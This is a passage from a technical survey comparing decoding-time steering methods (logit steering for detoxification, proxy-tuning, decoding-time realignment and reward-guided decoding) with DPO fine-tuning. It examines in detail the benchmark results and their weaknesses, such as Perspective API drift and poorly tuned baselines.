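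| GPT-2, unsteered | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.57 | 0.87 | Weng and colleagues |
| DPO (fine-tuned) | 0.180 | 2.6% | 21.59 | 0.76 | Weng and colleagues |
| TRACE (logit steering) | 0.187 | 2.6% | 27.51 | 0.87 | Weng and colleagues |
| TRACE, stronger setting | 0.163 | 1.6% | 29.83 | 0.85 | Weng and colleagues |

Weng and colleagues ran TRACE and DPO themselves. They copied the results for DAPT, GeDi, PPLM and DExperts from Liu and colleagues, those for PPO and Quark from Lu and colleagues, and those for FUDGE and another method from a 2022 paper by Kumar and colleagues. Their figures for unsteered GPT-2 match neither earlier table and are apparently their own.

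The TRACE table mixes these results and leaves out the older GPT-2 one, so DAPT has a higher toxicity probability (36.0%) than the model it was meant to detoxify (25.4%). The likely cause is that Perspective changed in the meantime. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored old texts and found that the number of toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The score for the opening "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. When they rescored the same texts from a detoxification method published only months earlier, average maximum toxicity fell 29%, from 0.332 to 0.236. GPT-2's fell by a similar 27% between the two sets of results above, from 0.527 to 0.385.

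When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the DExperts comparison, most methods kept their relative positions, but DAPT looked less toxic than before. They advise researchers to rescore every published text before comparing it with a new one, and to treat old scores as outdated when the texts are unavailable.

The perplexities are also hard to compare across papers. Weng and colleagues cross out the figures for PPO and Quark in their table because they consider a perplexity far below GPT-2's a sign of repetitive or unnatural text. However, Lu and colleagues measured GPT-2 at 11.31, less than half the figure in the other two papers. On that scale, PPO's 14.27 and Quark's 12.47 are slightly above the base model, as one would expect from generators that have lost a little fluency. There is better evidence of repetitive or unnatural text for DPO, which Weng and colleagues measured on the same scale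 as their own GPT-2. DPO had a lower perplexity than the base model and used fewer distinct token pairs. The entropy of its continuations, a measure of how varied they are, was 39.5, compared with 52.1 for GPT-2 and 52.5 for TRACE.

The comparison between TRACE and DPO is therefore the most useful one in the table. On GPT-2 Large, the two were about equally toxic and TRACE kept more variety. On Gemma-2B, a newer model from Google, toxicity probability was 23% for the base model, 6% for DPO and 2% for TRACE. With GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge, TRACE and DPO had nearly the same nontoxicity scores on Gemma, at 4.69 and 4.65 out of 5, but DPO scored higher for fluency, at 3.94 to TRACE's 3.72. Weng and colleagues report only one DPO result per base model, so DPO might have kept more variety with a different KL penalty, and they did not have human readers rate the text.

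TRACE trained its token weights on Perspective scores for continuations of RealToxicityPrompts, much as PPO and Quark had used those scores as a reward. When trained on these scores, logit steering did as well as a fine-tuned generator. This suggests that much of DExperts' deficit against PPO and Quark came from its training target, although this can't be checked directly because Perspective has changed.

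### Toxicity scores and human judgement

All of these rankings depend on one classifier, and Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, questioned how much its scores mean. Using a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, they tested PPLM, cleaner training data and a filter that rejected toxic outputs. On nontoxic prompts, combining all three cut the toxicity probability from 44% to 1%. They then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per system.

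The average human rating and the average Perspective score mostly fell together, so large differences in the table, such as the one between unsteered GPT-2 and DExperts, probably reflect something readers would notice. But after strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with high Perspective scores for individual texts.

This effect can arise simply because toxic texts become rarer. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags one harmless text in 200. If 300 of 10,000 texts are toxic, it flags 270 of them and about 49 harmless ones, so 15% of its alarms are false. If detoxification leaves only 20 toxic texts, it flags 18 of them and about 50 harmless ones, so 73% of its alarms are false. A system trained directly on the classifier's scores has the opposite problem. It learns to avoid the false alarms too, and the toxic text that remains is mostly the kind the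 classifier misses. The difference between PPO's 4.4% and Quark's 3.5% over 10,000 prompts is larger than chance would explain, but readers may not notice it, and the raters in Lu and colleagues' experiment did not.

Welbl and colleagues also criticise the test's 20-token limit, which may be too short to judge what a sentence means and can cut a word into a fragment that looks like an insult. Perspective and the human raters tended to agree more on longer continuations. The raters only partly agreed with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for the unmodified model (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Toxicity is thus partly subjective, since it depends on the reader and the setting.

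A more serious objection is that toxicity classifiers misjudge some people's speech. They tend to give higher scores to African-American English and to texts that only mention certain groups, such as gay people. A generator steered or trained by these scores learns to avoid such texts as well as insults. Welbl and colleagues found that detoxified models became worse at modelling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. They describe this as consistent with *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu and colleagues, 2021), which showed that detoxification can amplify social biases. Neither logit steering nor fine-tuning avoids the problem, because the bias is in the labels or scores that both use. Liu and colleagues acknowledged this bias and said they added human ratings because of it. Lu and colleagues replied that Quark would improve as classifiers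 did, which is true of any method that takes its target from a classifier.

Researchers were still using the test in 2025. Zhuang and Sun (2025), in *PG-CE*, replaced Perspective with a classifier trained to imitate it. This avoided the service's usage limits and meant that the same classifier scored every system. On 7,785 nontoxic prompts, DExperts had a toxicity probability of 10.0% and DAPT 18.9%, a much smaller gap than in 2021. On 2,122 toxic prompts, the figures were 42.2% and 57.0%. DExperts lost more fluency than the original results suggested, with a perplexity of 32.55 on the nontoxic prompts against 19.72 for DAPT and 11.29 for GPT-2. Zhuang and Sun's own fine-tuned system was more toxic than DExperts, at 21.2%, but had a perplexity of 12.31.

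Researchers will soon have to rely on substitute judges, because Perspective API will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement and document how heavily researchers came to depend on one proprietary tool. After the shutdown, anyone who wants to compare a new method with DExperts, PPO or Quark will have to rescore all the texts with another classifier, after regenerating any that nobody kept.

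## Proxy-tuning: applying a small model's training to a large one

DExperts steers a model with two guides trained for a single attribute, such as civility. The same arithmetic can transfer everything a small model learned in preference tuning. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) calls this emulated fine-tuning, and *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) calls it proxy-tuning. Both groups worked with model families such as Meta's Llama 2, which comes in several sizes, each in an untuned and a tuned version, so they could compare a steered large model with the directly tuned version of the same model.

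### Three models at each step

The method runs a large untuned model, a small untuned model and the small model's tuned version. The steered logits are

z(large) + z(small, tuned) − z(small, untuned).

This is the DExperts formula with α = 1, the small tuned model as the expert and its untuned version as the anti-expert.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The only candidates for the next token are "Paris" (the right answer), "Beijing" and "1955", the year of his birth. The large untuned model gives them probabilities of 0.35, 0.05 and 0.60, because it has learned the facts but often produces the wrong kind of answer. The small untuned model gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. Tuning trains the small model to answer with a place, but not which one, so its tuned version gives 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The ratios of tuned to untuned probability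 are therefore 1.96, 1.96 and 0.04. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios and normalizing gives about 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03. This nearly eliminates the year and keeps "Paris" seven times as likely as "Beijing", as in the large model.

### The difference as an implicit reward

DPO relies on working back from a model to its reward, and Mitchell and colleagues do the same with a finished model. For any tuned model q and the model p it started from, they define the reward of a text y for a prompt x as log(q(y | x)/p(y | x)). With β = 1, the formula for the best preference-tuned model then gives exactly q. Every tuned model is therefore the ideal result of preference tuning for some reward, even if its developers never wrote one down.

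This implicit reward is the sum of per-token log-ratios, each equal to the difference between the two models' logits, apart from a constant that the softmax cancels. Proxy-tuning thus steers the large model with a reward taken from the two small models. The reward approximates what annotators preferred if PPO or DPO produced the small tuned model, but measures resemblance to the training examples if supervised fine-tuning produced it.

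The transfer is only approximate, however, because proxy-tuning omits part of the soft value that exact steering adds. The omitted part accounts for the text still to come, and equals the log of the average ratio q/p over continuations generated by the large model. If the small untuned model generated them, the average would be exactly 1 and its log zero, so omitting the term would change nothing. The large model generates different continuations, so the average generally differs from one token to the next.

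### How much of the gap it closes

Liu, Han and colleagues measure success by the "gap closed". They subtract the untuned large model's score from the steered model's score, then divide by the difference between the tuned and untuned large models' scores. Zero means steering had no effect on the score, and 100% means it matched the tuned large model's score.

"Tuning Language Models by Proxy" steered the 70-billion-parameter (70B) Llama 2 base model with two 7B models, the Llama 2 base model and the chat model Meta had trained from it with supervised examples and human preferences. It compared the result with Meta's 70B chat model. The tests were GSM8K for arithmetic, ToxiGen for whether a model continues a list of hateful statements, TruthfulQA for questions that invite common misconceptions, and AlpacaFarm for 805 open-ended instructions. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 judged each answer against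 one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

On average, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap at 70B and 91% at 13B. The table breaks down the 70B result. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores, the final one as if the small chat model's own answers came from a steered 70B model.

| Test (all figures in %) | 70B untuned | 7B chat | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat | Gap closed | Gap closed by 7B chat alone |
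| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, correct | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53 | 32 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice, correct | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65 | 52 |
| TruthfulQA, open answers, true and informative | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121 | 107 |
| ToxiGen, toxic (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| AlpacaFarm, wins | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97 | 91 |

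The small chat model alone would close about 76% of the gap, so proxy-tuning the large model adds only about 12 percentage points to reach 88%. An untuned model rarely answers instructions properly, so almost any chat model scores far above it. Safety is the extreme case, because the 7B chat model already had a perfect score and the large model could not improve on it.

The steered model has the most room for improvement in arithmetic, where it scored 32.0% against the chat model's 51.8%. On open-ended TruthfulQA questions, its answers were true more often than the chat model's (92.3% against 85.8%) and only slightly less informative. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that steering may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages.

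To control the training data better, Liu, Han and colleagues ran a further experiment in which they fine-tuned each size of Llama 2 themselves on the same examples. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the proxy-tuned 70B model scored 62.7% and the fully fine-tuned one 63.1%. On GSM8K, the scores were 53.9% and 67.9%. But LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, reached 75.3% on TriviaQA. Proxy-tuning therefore closed 98% of the gap to full fine-tuning on that test but only 58% of the gap to LoRA, so the measure depends heavily on how well the researchers tuned the comparison model. Training the 70B model with LoRA also took about 15 times as long as training the 7B model.

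### Open-ended helpfulness

Of these tests, AlpacaFarm comes closest to measuring subjective quality, because its requests are open-ended. The steered 70B model trailed the chat model by only 2.4 points. With 805 questions, the standard error of that difference is about 1.5 points, so the two may be equally good by the judge's ratings. But the test leaves little room to tell good answers from better ones, since even the 7B chat model won 82.5% of its comparisons. No human readers compared the steered and tuned models.

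Mitchell and colleagues use a stricter measure, which starts the scale at the small tuned model's score. They call the transfer from small to large "up-scaling" and also tried the reverse, adding a large model's tuning to a small untuned one. They tested the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families on 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. They used GPT-4 to count factual errors and estimate the probability that a critical user would be satisfied.

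Up-scaling closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large tuned models. It also improved helpfulness, but by less. Adding large-scale tuning to a small model improved helpfulness more than adding small-scale tuning to a large model. This suggests that helpfulness depends more on what a model learns in tuning than in pretraining, and in up-scaling the tuning comes from the small model.

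On the same stricter scale, the proxy-tuning scores don't show this pattern consistently. At 70B, steering closed 70% of the remaining gap on AlpacaFarm and 31% on GSM8K. At 13B, it closed 19% and 36%. The AlpacaFarm gaps are only 7.9 and 4.8 points, so their percentages are rough. The judges are another weakness. Mitchell and colleagues checked GPT-4 against people only on whether an answer contained a factual error, and the two agreed 61% of the time. They examined 30 disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them, but satisfaction can't be checked against a correct answer in the same way.

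Proxy-tuning changes style. On TruthfulQA, Liu, Han and colleagues found that it most raised the probability of openings such as "Additionally" and "While", and of phrases that question a premise or decline to answer. On AlpacaFarm, it changed the untuned 13B model's top choice for 17.3% of tokens, mostly near the start of an answer. These openings and phrases are typical of a chat assistant, though, and proxy-tuning for exciting or funny prose would need a small model that had learned to write it.

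### Changing the strength of alignment after training

A developer who preference-tunes a model has to choose β, the weight of the KL penalty, before training. Trying another value normally means training again. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, avoid this by mixing the logits of the reference model and one aligned (preference-tuned) model:

λ × z(aligned) + (1 − λ) × z(reference).

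λ = 0 gives the reference model, λ = 1 gives the aligned model, and λ = 2 doubles the difference between their logits. The aim is to imitate a model trained with a penalty of β/λ, so λ = 2 stands for half the original penalty.

For complete texts, the relationship is exact if the first training run reached its optimum. Dividing β by λ raises exp(r/β) to the power λ, so the new optimum is proportional to p(y | x) × (q(y | x)/p(y | x))^λ. Applying the power one token at a time is exact at λ = 0 and λ = 1 but generally approximate at other values, again because it leaves out the average over endings.

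Suppose the reference model begins with A or B equally often. A has one ending, and B has two equally likely endings, one good and one bad. The aligned model also begins with A or B equally often, but after B it writes the good ending 90% of the time. With λ = 2, the exact mixture starts with B 62% of the time because B can lead to the good ending. Mixing logits token by token starts with B 50% of the time because both models give the first token the same probabilities.

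The approximation worked well on summaries. Liu, Guo and colleagues trained the language model T5-Large with a reward learned from human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then retrained it with penalties of different strengths. An LLM judge, PaLM 2, compared summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixed and retrained models generally had similar win rates, even at values of λ above 1. Both sets of win rates also showed that the original penalty had been too strong.

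Setting λ too high ruins the text. When prompted to rewrite arguments as natural prose, PaLM 2 invented fewer claims at λ = 2, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and added gibberish. Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, found a similar limit with image generators. Mixtures with λ between 0 and 1 scored almost the same as retrained models on a reward model of people's image preferences, but values above 1 could degrade the images.

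Realignment makes comparisons with logit steering fairer, because researchers can vary the strength of a fine-tuned generator as easily as that of the baseline. But realignment also roughly doubles the time and memory needed for generation. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) therefore trains a single model to reproduce the mixture, which moves the extra computation back into training.

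### Testing the limits

Proxy-tuning runs two extra models at every step. When the three models ran one after another, generation took about 1.5 times as long as with the tuned 70B model and 2.4 times as long as with the tuned 13B model. Mitchell and colleagues made generation nearly 2.5 times faster, without changing the text, with speculative decoding, in which the small tuned model drafts several tokens and the other two models check them all at once.

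The method also needs the large model's logits, which commercial services often withhold. OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 returned log probabilities for only the top five tokens, too few to steer a story, so Liu, Han and colleagues had to restrict their test to multiple-choice questions about recent news. Proxy-tuning raised accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%.

A third requirement, a shared vocabulary, is no longer strict. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) convert each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte, so that every model's predictions cover the same 256 possible bytes. Steering Llama 3.1 8B with OLMo 2 1B in this way raised its GSM8K accuracy from 55.3% to 76.6%. The small tuned model alone scored 51.9%.

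On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended instructions, Hayase and colleagues' table lists 33.5% for both the small tuned model and the steered Llama. By these figures, the larger model added nothing to helpfulness, but the researchers claim an improvement on every test, so one figure may be a misprint. The comparison did not include a directly tuned Llama to show how much improvement was possible.

The limits of what the small model has learned are harder to overcome. Liu, Han and colleagues used a 7B model trained on Python code to steer the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. In three of four comparisons, the steered model did worse than the 7B code model alone. The steered 70B model solved 70.7% of one set of problems, while a code model of the same size solved 89.2%. The larger models' general training apparently added little to the small model's specialised skill.

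Several 2025 papers use the same transfer for reasoning. *RAST* takes the logit difference from a small model tuned by reinforcement learning, and *ProxyThinker* does the same for questions about images. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* reports that the transfer also works between model families. These papers test problems with right answers, so they provide little evidence of whether the transfer works for readers' tastes.

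In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) test whether mixed logits can reproduce the results of reinforcement learning. They tune copies of one model, usually the 0.6B Qwen3, for different rewards. To predict the result of training on a new reward, they take the difference between each tuned copy's logits and the original model's, then add a weighted sum of these differences to the original's logits. They then train on the new reward and compare the result with the prediction. Each language experiment uses models of a single size, so these experiments don't test transfer from a small model to a large one. The texts were scored by reward functions rather than readers.

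When the new reward combined old rewards that came from reward models, the mixture achieved 78% to 108% of the gain from actual training. But a high score did not guarantee that the mixture wrote like the trained model. With copies tuned by DPO on simple text measures such as readability, the mixture also recovered most of the gain after its strength was adjusted, but its next-token probabilities matched the trained model's more closely than the untuned model's did in only 13 of 32 cases.

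The mixture worked less well on rewards that none of the copies had been trained on. Hamidieh and colleagues first measured how well the existing logit differences could predict each new reward's scores. The mixture failed on a reward if it recovered less than half the gain and was no closer to the trained model than the untuned model was. It failed on 3 of the 23 rewards with good predictions and on 15 of the other 27. Raising the steering strength did not close the gap between the two groups, even when the researchers used the trained model to choose the best strength for each reward.

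## Reward-guided decoding against DPO

Proxy-tuning gets its steering signal from a small preference-tuned model, while reward-guided decoding uses a reward model's score in place of FUDGE's classifier. The controlled attribute is then annotator preference rather than sentiment or topic. DPO is a natural alternative because it can learn from the same preference pairs as the reward model.

Most of the comparisons use HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations with an AI assistant. Each of its 112,000 training examples has a prompt and two replies, and crowd workers marked which reply was more helpful and harmless.

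### Steering with an ordinary reward model

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, steer with a reward model of the usual kind, trained on complete replies. For each new token, ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search) goes through four steps:

1. The base model scores its vocabulary, and ARGS keeps the k most likely tokens.
2. ARGS appends each of these tokens to the text so far and runs the reward model on the k results.
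3. It multiplies each reward by a steering strength w and adds the product to the token's logit, which gives z(a) + w × r(s + a).
4. It appends the token with the highest total and starts again. A second version samples from the softmax of the totals instead.

In the earlier example, the words that could follow "The film was" had probabilities of 0.6 for "fine", 0.3 for "long" and 0.1 for "thrilling". Their logarithms, −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, can serve as logits. Suppose the reward model gives the three openings scores of 0.2, 0 and 1.5. With w = 1, the totals are −0.31, −1.20 and −0.80, so ARGS selects "fine". With w = 1.5, they are −0.21, −1.20 and −0.05, so it selects "thrilling".

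Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on the preferred replies in HH-RLHF. Their reward model picked the annotators' choice in 74.58% of validation pairs. They set w to 1.5 and k to 10, which gave the highest average reward on validation data. With these settings, steering raised the average reward by 19.56% over the unsteered model. However, the same reward model steered and scored the replies, so the gain mainly shows that the search finds replies this model scores highly. GPT-4 compared replies to 300 prompts and rated ARGS better than or equal to the unsteered model in 64.33% of cases. This figure includes ties, so a method no better than the baseline could also score above 50%.

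### What a reward model knows about half a reply

Exact steering would add the soft value of s + a, which accounts for all the ways the text could end. ARGS instead adds the reward model's score for the partial text s + a, although the reward model was trained only on complete replies. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves in Theorem 1 that a reward model can minimise the Bradley–Terry loss on full texts and still give partial texts arbitrary scores, so the score ARGS adds may be meaningless.

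The proof treats a text's reward as the sum of its tokens' rewards, but training determines only the total. If a three-token reply should score 2, token rewards of 2, 0 and 0 give the same training loss as 0, 0 and 2, or 5, −9 and 6. The first token alone would score 2, 0 or 5, depending on the split. If the whole reward falls on the last token, every earlier fragment scores zero and steering has no effect until the reply is nearly over.

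The theorem describes what training fails to rule out, but a real network may still score fragments sensibly because they resemble complete texts. Rashid and colleagues checked this on 40 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They cut a quarter of the pairs to 25% of their length, a quarter to 50% and a quarter to 75%, and left the rest whole. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model's scores matched their choices on 50% of the pairs cut to 25%, 43% of those cut to 50%, 50% of those cut to 75% and 80% of the complete pairs. These results are consistent with the theorem, but each figure comes from ten pairs at most, and people also have to guess how an unfinished summary will turn out.

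ARGS's results suggest that the scores for fragments are poor but not useless. On the same summarising task, unsteered GPT-2 Large averaged −0.11 on a separate reward model, and ARGS averaged 1.57. ARGS appeared to make English–German translation worse, as the average BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, fell from 31.7 to 29.4, although the margins of error were over three points.

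### Four ways to value an opening

Researchers have since trained scorers for unfinished text, but they disagree about what the score should be. A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose β = 1 and the base model is equally likely to begin with opening A or opening B. A leads to a reward of 3 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, while B always leads to a reward of 1.

B has the higher expected reward (1.0, against 0.6 for A), but A has the higher soft value (ln(0.2 × e³ + 0.8), or about 1.57, against 1.0 for B). The order changes because steering continues after the opening. After A, the unsteered model reaches the good ending 20% of the time, while the exactly steered model reaches it 83% of the time. Exact steering therefore begins 64% of texts with A.

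The scorer in Mudgal and colleagues' Controlled Decoding is trained to predict the expected reward, using texts that the base model has finished and a reward model has scored. This avoids the problem with fragments, because the reward model only has to score complete texts. However, as Rashid and colleagues point out, a new base model needs new samples and a new scorer. In the example, decoding with a perfect scorer of this kind would begin with A only 40% of the time.

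Rashid and colleagues' remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on fragments. They cut both replies in a preference pair to the same length and assume that the start of the preferred reply is preferred too. Like FUDGE's labels for unfinished reviews, these labels look wrong for any single fragment but become informative over many. With unlimited data, the difference between two fragments' scores gives the probability that a full reply starting with the first will be preferred to one starting with the second. By this measure A is a poor opening, because replies that start with it usually get the reward of 0 and lose to B.

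Their Theorem 3 states what this remedy cannot achieve. For each length i, one can apply the preference-tuning formula to fragments of exactly i tokens, which gives a distribution qᵢ. PARGS chooses its next token in proportion to

qᵢ(s + a) / qᵢ₋₁(s).

For a single preference-tuned model, the numerator and denominator of this fraction would come from the same distribution over complete texts. In PARGS they come from two different distributions, so even perfect training does not in general reproduce what PPO or DPO aims for. Rashid and colleagues accept this mismatch so that the method can run one token at a time.

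Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, change the form of the reward model. Theirs is itself a language model, g, and the reward of a reply is the log-probability that g gives it. That is a sum over tokens, so every token gets its own reward. Training still uses complete pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss, which raises g's probability for the preferred reply relative to the other. During generation, the steered probability of a token is proportional to

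p(a | s) × g(a | s)^(1/β).

Like GeDi's guide, g scores the whole vocabulary at once, so GenARM runs its reward model once per token where ARGS needs k runs.

Xu and colleagues prove that this form can express any preference. Dividing the exponential of any reward by the sum of the exponentials over all possible replies gives a probability distribution whose logarithm differs from the original reward only by a constant for each prompt. Because probabilities must add up to one, g's probabilities for complete texts also determine its probability for every opening, which removes the freedom that Theorem 1 relies on.

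But the theorem concerns the reward, and the formula for choosing tokens is an approximation. As in proxy-tuning, it leaves out an average over the base model's endings. In the example, the score g assigns to A includes the exponential of each ending's reward, however rarely the base model would write that ending. Even with a perfect g, GenARM would begin with A 89% of the time instead of 64%.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, propose a fourth target, the reward of the best possible ending. Searching all endings is impossible, so they impose a condition on neighbouring scores:

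V(s) = max over a of V(s + a).

The reward model FaRMA must give an opening the same score as its best one-token extension. If this holds at every length, each opening's score equals the highest reward reachable from it. FaRMA also scores every token in the vocabulary in one call. On the Reddit summaries, its average generation time was 2.99 seconds, compared with 19.4 seconds for earlier reward-guided methods.

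The table applies each rule to the two openings, assuming perfect training. For PARGS, it also assumes that the preference pairs come from the base model and that annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

| Quantity added to the logits | Score of A | Score of B | Texts beginning with A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft value (exact steering) | 1.57 | 1.00 | 64% |
| Expected reward (Controlled Decoding) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40% |
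| Score learned from fragment pairs (PARGS) | −0.44 | 0.00 | 39% |
| Token's log-probability under g (GenARM) | −0.12 | −2.17 | 89% |
| Reward of the best ending (FaRMA) | 3.00 | 1.00 | 88% |

Rashid and colleagues argue that an opening should be valued by the reward of its best ending, and they give an example where Controlled Decoding, which uses the expected reward, chooses badly. One opening leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The expected rewards are 0 and 4, so Controlled Decoding prefers the second opening, although only the first can lead to the best reply. Rashid and colleagues conclude that an opening's value should not depend on the base model, since that is the model being improved.

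This conclusion goes too far if the aim is to match preference tuning. With β = 1, the soft values are about 5.3 and 4, so exact steering also favors the first opening, even though its values depend on the base model. That dependence is also useful. Suppose the base model would reach A's good ending only once in a thousand times. FaRMA's score for A would still be 3, and it would still begin with A in 88% of texts. With β = 1, the steered model would reach the good ending in only 2% of the texts that begin with A and get no reward in the rest.

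### Head-to-head results

Rashid and colleagues (2024) compared PARGS with DPO on three tasks, using GPT-4 as the judge. *LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed results on HH-RLHF and compares its own method and several earlier ones with DPO. Its experiments used the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B from the ARGS experiments as the base model, and GPT-4o judged replies to 300 test prompts.

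LLMdoctor first identifies the important tokens in each reply in the preference data. It runs the base model on the reply twice, once with instructions to be a thorough assistant and once with instructions to be "LazyBot", which loses points for explanations and examples. Tokens whose probability differs greatly between the two runs count as important, and get a positive reward in preferred replies and a negative one in rejected replies. All other tokens get zero. LLMdoctor then trains a small "doctor" model on these rewards with a flow objective, which makes the doctor's log-probability for each stretch of text match the change in a learned score from the start of the stretch to the end. At generation time, LLMdoctor multiplies the base model's probabilities by a power of the doctor's, as GenARM does with g.

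| Steering method | Base model and prompts | Steering wins | Ties | DPO wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PARGS | GPT-2 Large, Reddit summaries | 59% | 1% | 40% |
| PARGS | Llama 2 7B, HH-RLHF | 27% | 14% | 59% |
| PARGS | Zephyr-7B, UltraFeedback | 65% | 7% | 28% |
| ARGS | LLaMA-7B, HH-RLHF | 24.5% | 3.4% | 72.1% |
| GenARM | LLaMA-7B, HH-RLHF | 49.6% | 5.3% | 45.1% |
| LLMdoctor | LLaMA-7B, HH-RLHF | 57.8% | 6.4% | 35.8% |

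If each tie counts as half a win, LLMdoctor scores 61.0% against DPO, GenARM 52.3% and ARGS 26.2%. With 300 prompts, the standard error is a little under three points, so LLMdoctor's lead is probably real for this judge and this DPO model, while GenARM and DPO are indistinguishable. Xu and colleagues had also claimed that GenARM matched DPO, and Shen and colleagues had no reason to overstate the performance of a competing method. But a weak DPO model would have raised GenARM's score as much as LLMdoctor's.

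The flow objective seems to account for most of LLMdoctor's advantage over GenARM. When Shen and colleagues replaced the flow objective and token rewards with simple regression on log-probability differences, its score against DPO fell to 52.8%, almost the same as GenARM's.

Part of the lead may reflect a preference for detail. LLMdoctor finds important tokens by contrasting a thorough assistant with one that avoids elaboration, and the judge's instructions list depth and detail among the criteria. The HH-RLHF scores are not corrected for length, but Shen and colleagues did correct for it in a second experiment, where a 7B doctor steered the 70B version of Tulu 2, a family of open models. In length-controlled comparisons against a fixed 7B model, LLMdoctor won 82.5% and a DPO-tuned 70B model won 82.0%, a negligible difference.

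The evidence on diversity is less clear. Shen and colleagues report that LLMdoctor's replies were more diverse than those of DPO, which had the lowest diversity of the methods they compared. However, they give LLMdoctor's diversity as 0.47 in one place and 0.88 in another for what appears to be the same configuration. Rashid and colleagues measured diversity on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions, by generating ten replies to each prompt and computing their overlap. The average overlap was 0.203 for PARGS and 0.206 for DPO, a difference within the margins of error.

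### How well the DPO models were tuned

Shen and colleagues call DPO a "full fine-tuning" method, meaning one that updates all the model's weights, but their reported settings suggest that they trained only LoRA adapters. The settings they list for all baselines include LoRA adapters of rank 16, three epochs (passes through the training data) and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. For the DPO model on HH-RLHF, they give one epoch, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and β = 0.1. The two descriptions are consistent only if the DPO settings override the common ones, in which case they trained the DPO adapters for one epoch at the higher rate.

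Using adapters may not have weakened DPO, since LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on trivia questions in the proxy-tuning experiments. The learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ is more worrying. It is a hundred times the rate Shen and colleagues used for their doctor model, and ten times the rate Rashid and colleagues used to train DPO with adapters of the same rank. If DPO did update all the weights, this rate would be very high for a 7B model and could have damaged it.

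LLMdoctor scored 93.0% against the unsteered model with greedy decoding and 61.0% against DPO. If the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, these scores imply that DPO would score about 89% against the unsteered model. The DPO model had therefore clearly learned what the judge preferred, but better settings might have closed the 11-point gap between LLMdoctor's 61.0% and an even 50%.

Shen and colleagues say that they took each baseline's settings from its original paper or tuned them on validation data. They do not say which they did for DPO, and they report no results for other settings. For LLMdoctor, they tried several values of the steering strength and of the threshold for ignoring unimportant tokens, and adopted the best, 0.8 and 0.5. They ran these trials on the HH-RLHF test set and scored them against the same DPO model. The headline result of 61.0% is the highest from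 those trials, so it probably overstates LLMdoctor's performance somewhat, even if the DPO model was well tuned.

Rashid and colleagues' wins over DPO raise similar doubts. On UltraFeedback, their DPO model had a lower average reward (−0.57) than the unsteered model (−0.18), according to a reward model not used for steering. DPO training had therefore made the model worse by the measure they used, so beating it shows little. In the one UltraFeedback example they print, the prompt is a question about how the Monkey King fought a vampire, and the DPO model's answer is a single sentence that does not explain how. Six people compared PARGS with DPO on this dataset and preferred PARGS in 60% of cases, with 25% ties, but they made only 20 comparisons.

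On HH-RLHF, DPO raised the average reward from −1.42 to −0.79, slightly above PARGS at −0.88, and GPT-4 preferred DPO by 59% to 27%. On summarisation, DPO raised the average reward from the unsteered model's −0.11 to 0.81, but PARGS reached 2.36 and GPT-4 preferred its summaries to DPO's. PPO reached 2.41 with the same base model, so DPO probably missed much of the possible improvement. GPT-4 preferred PARGS to PPO by only 56% to 44%.

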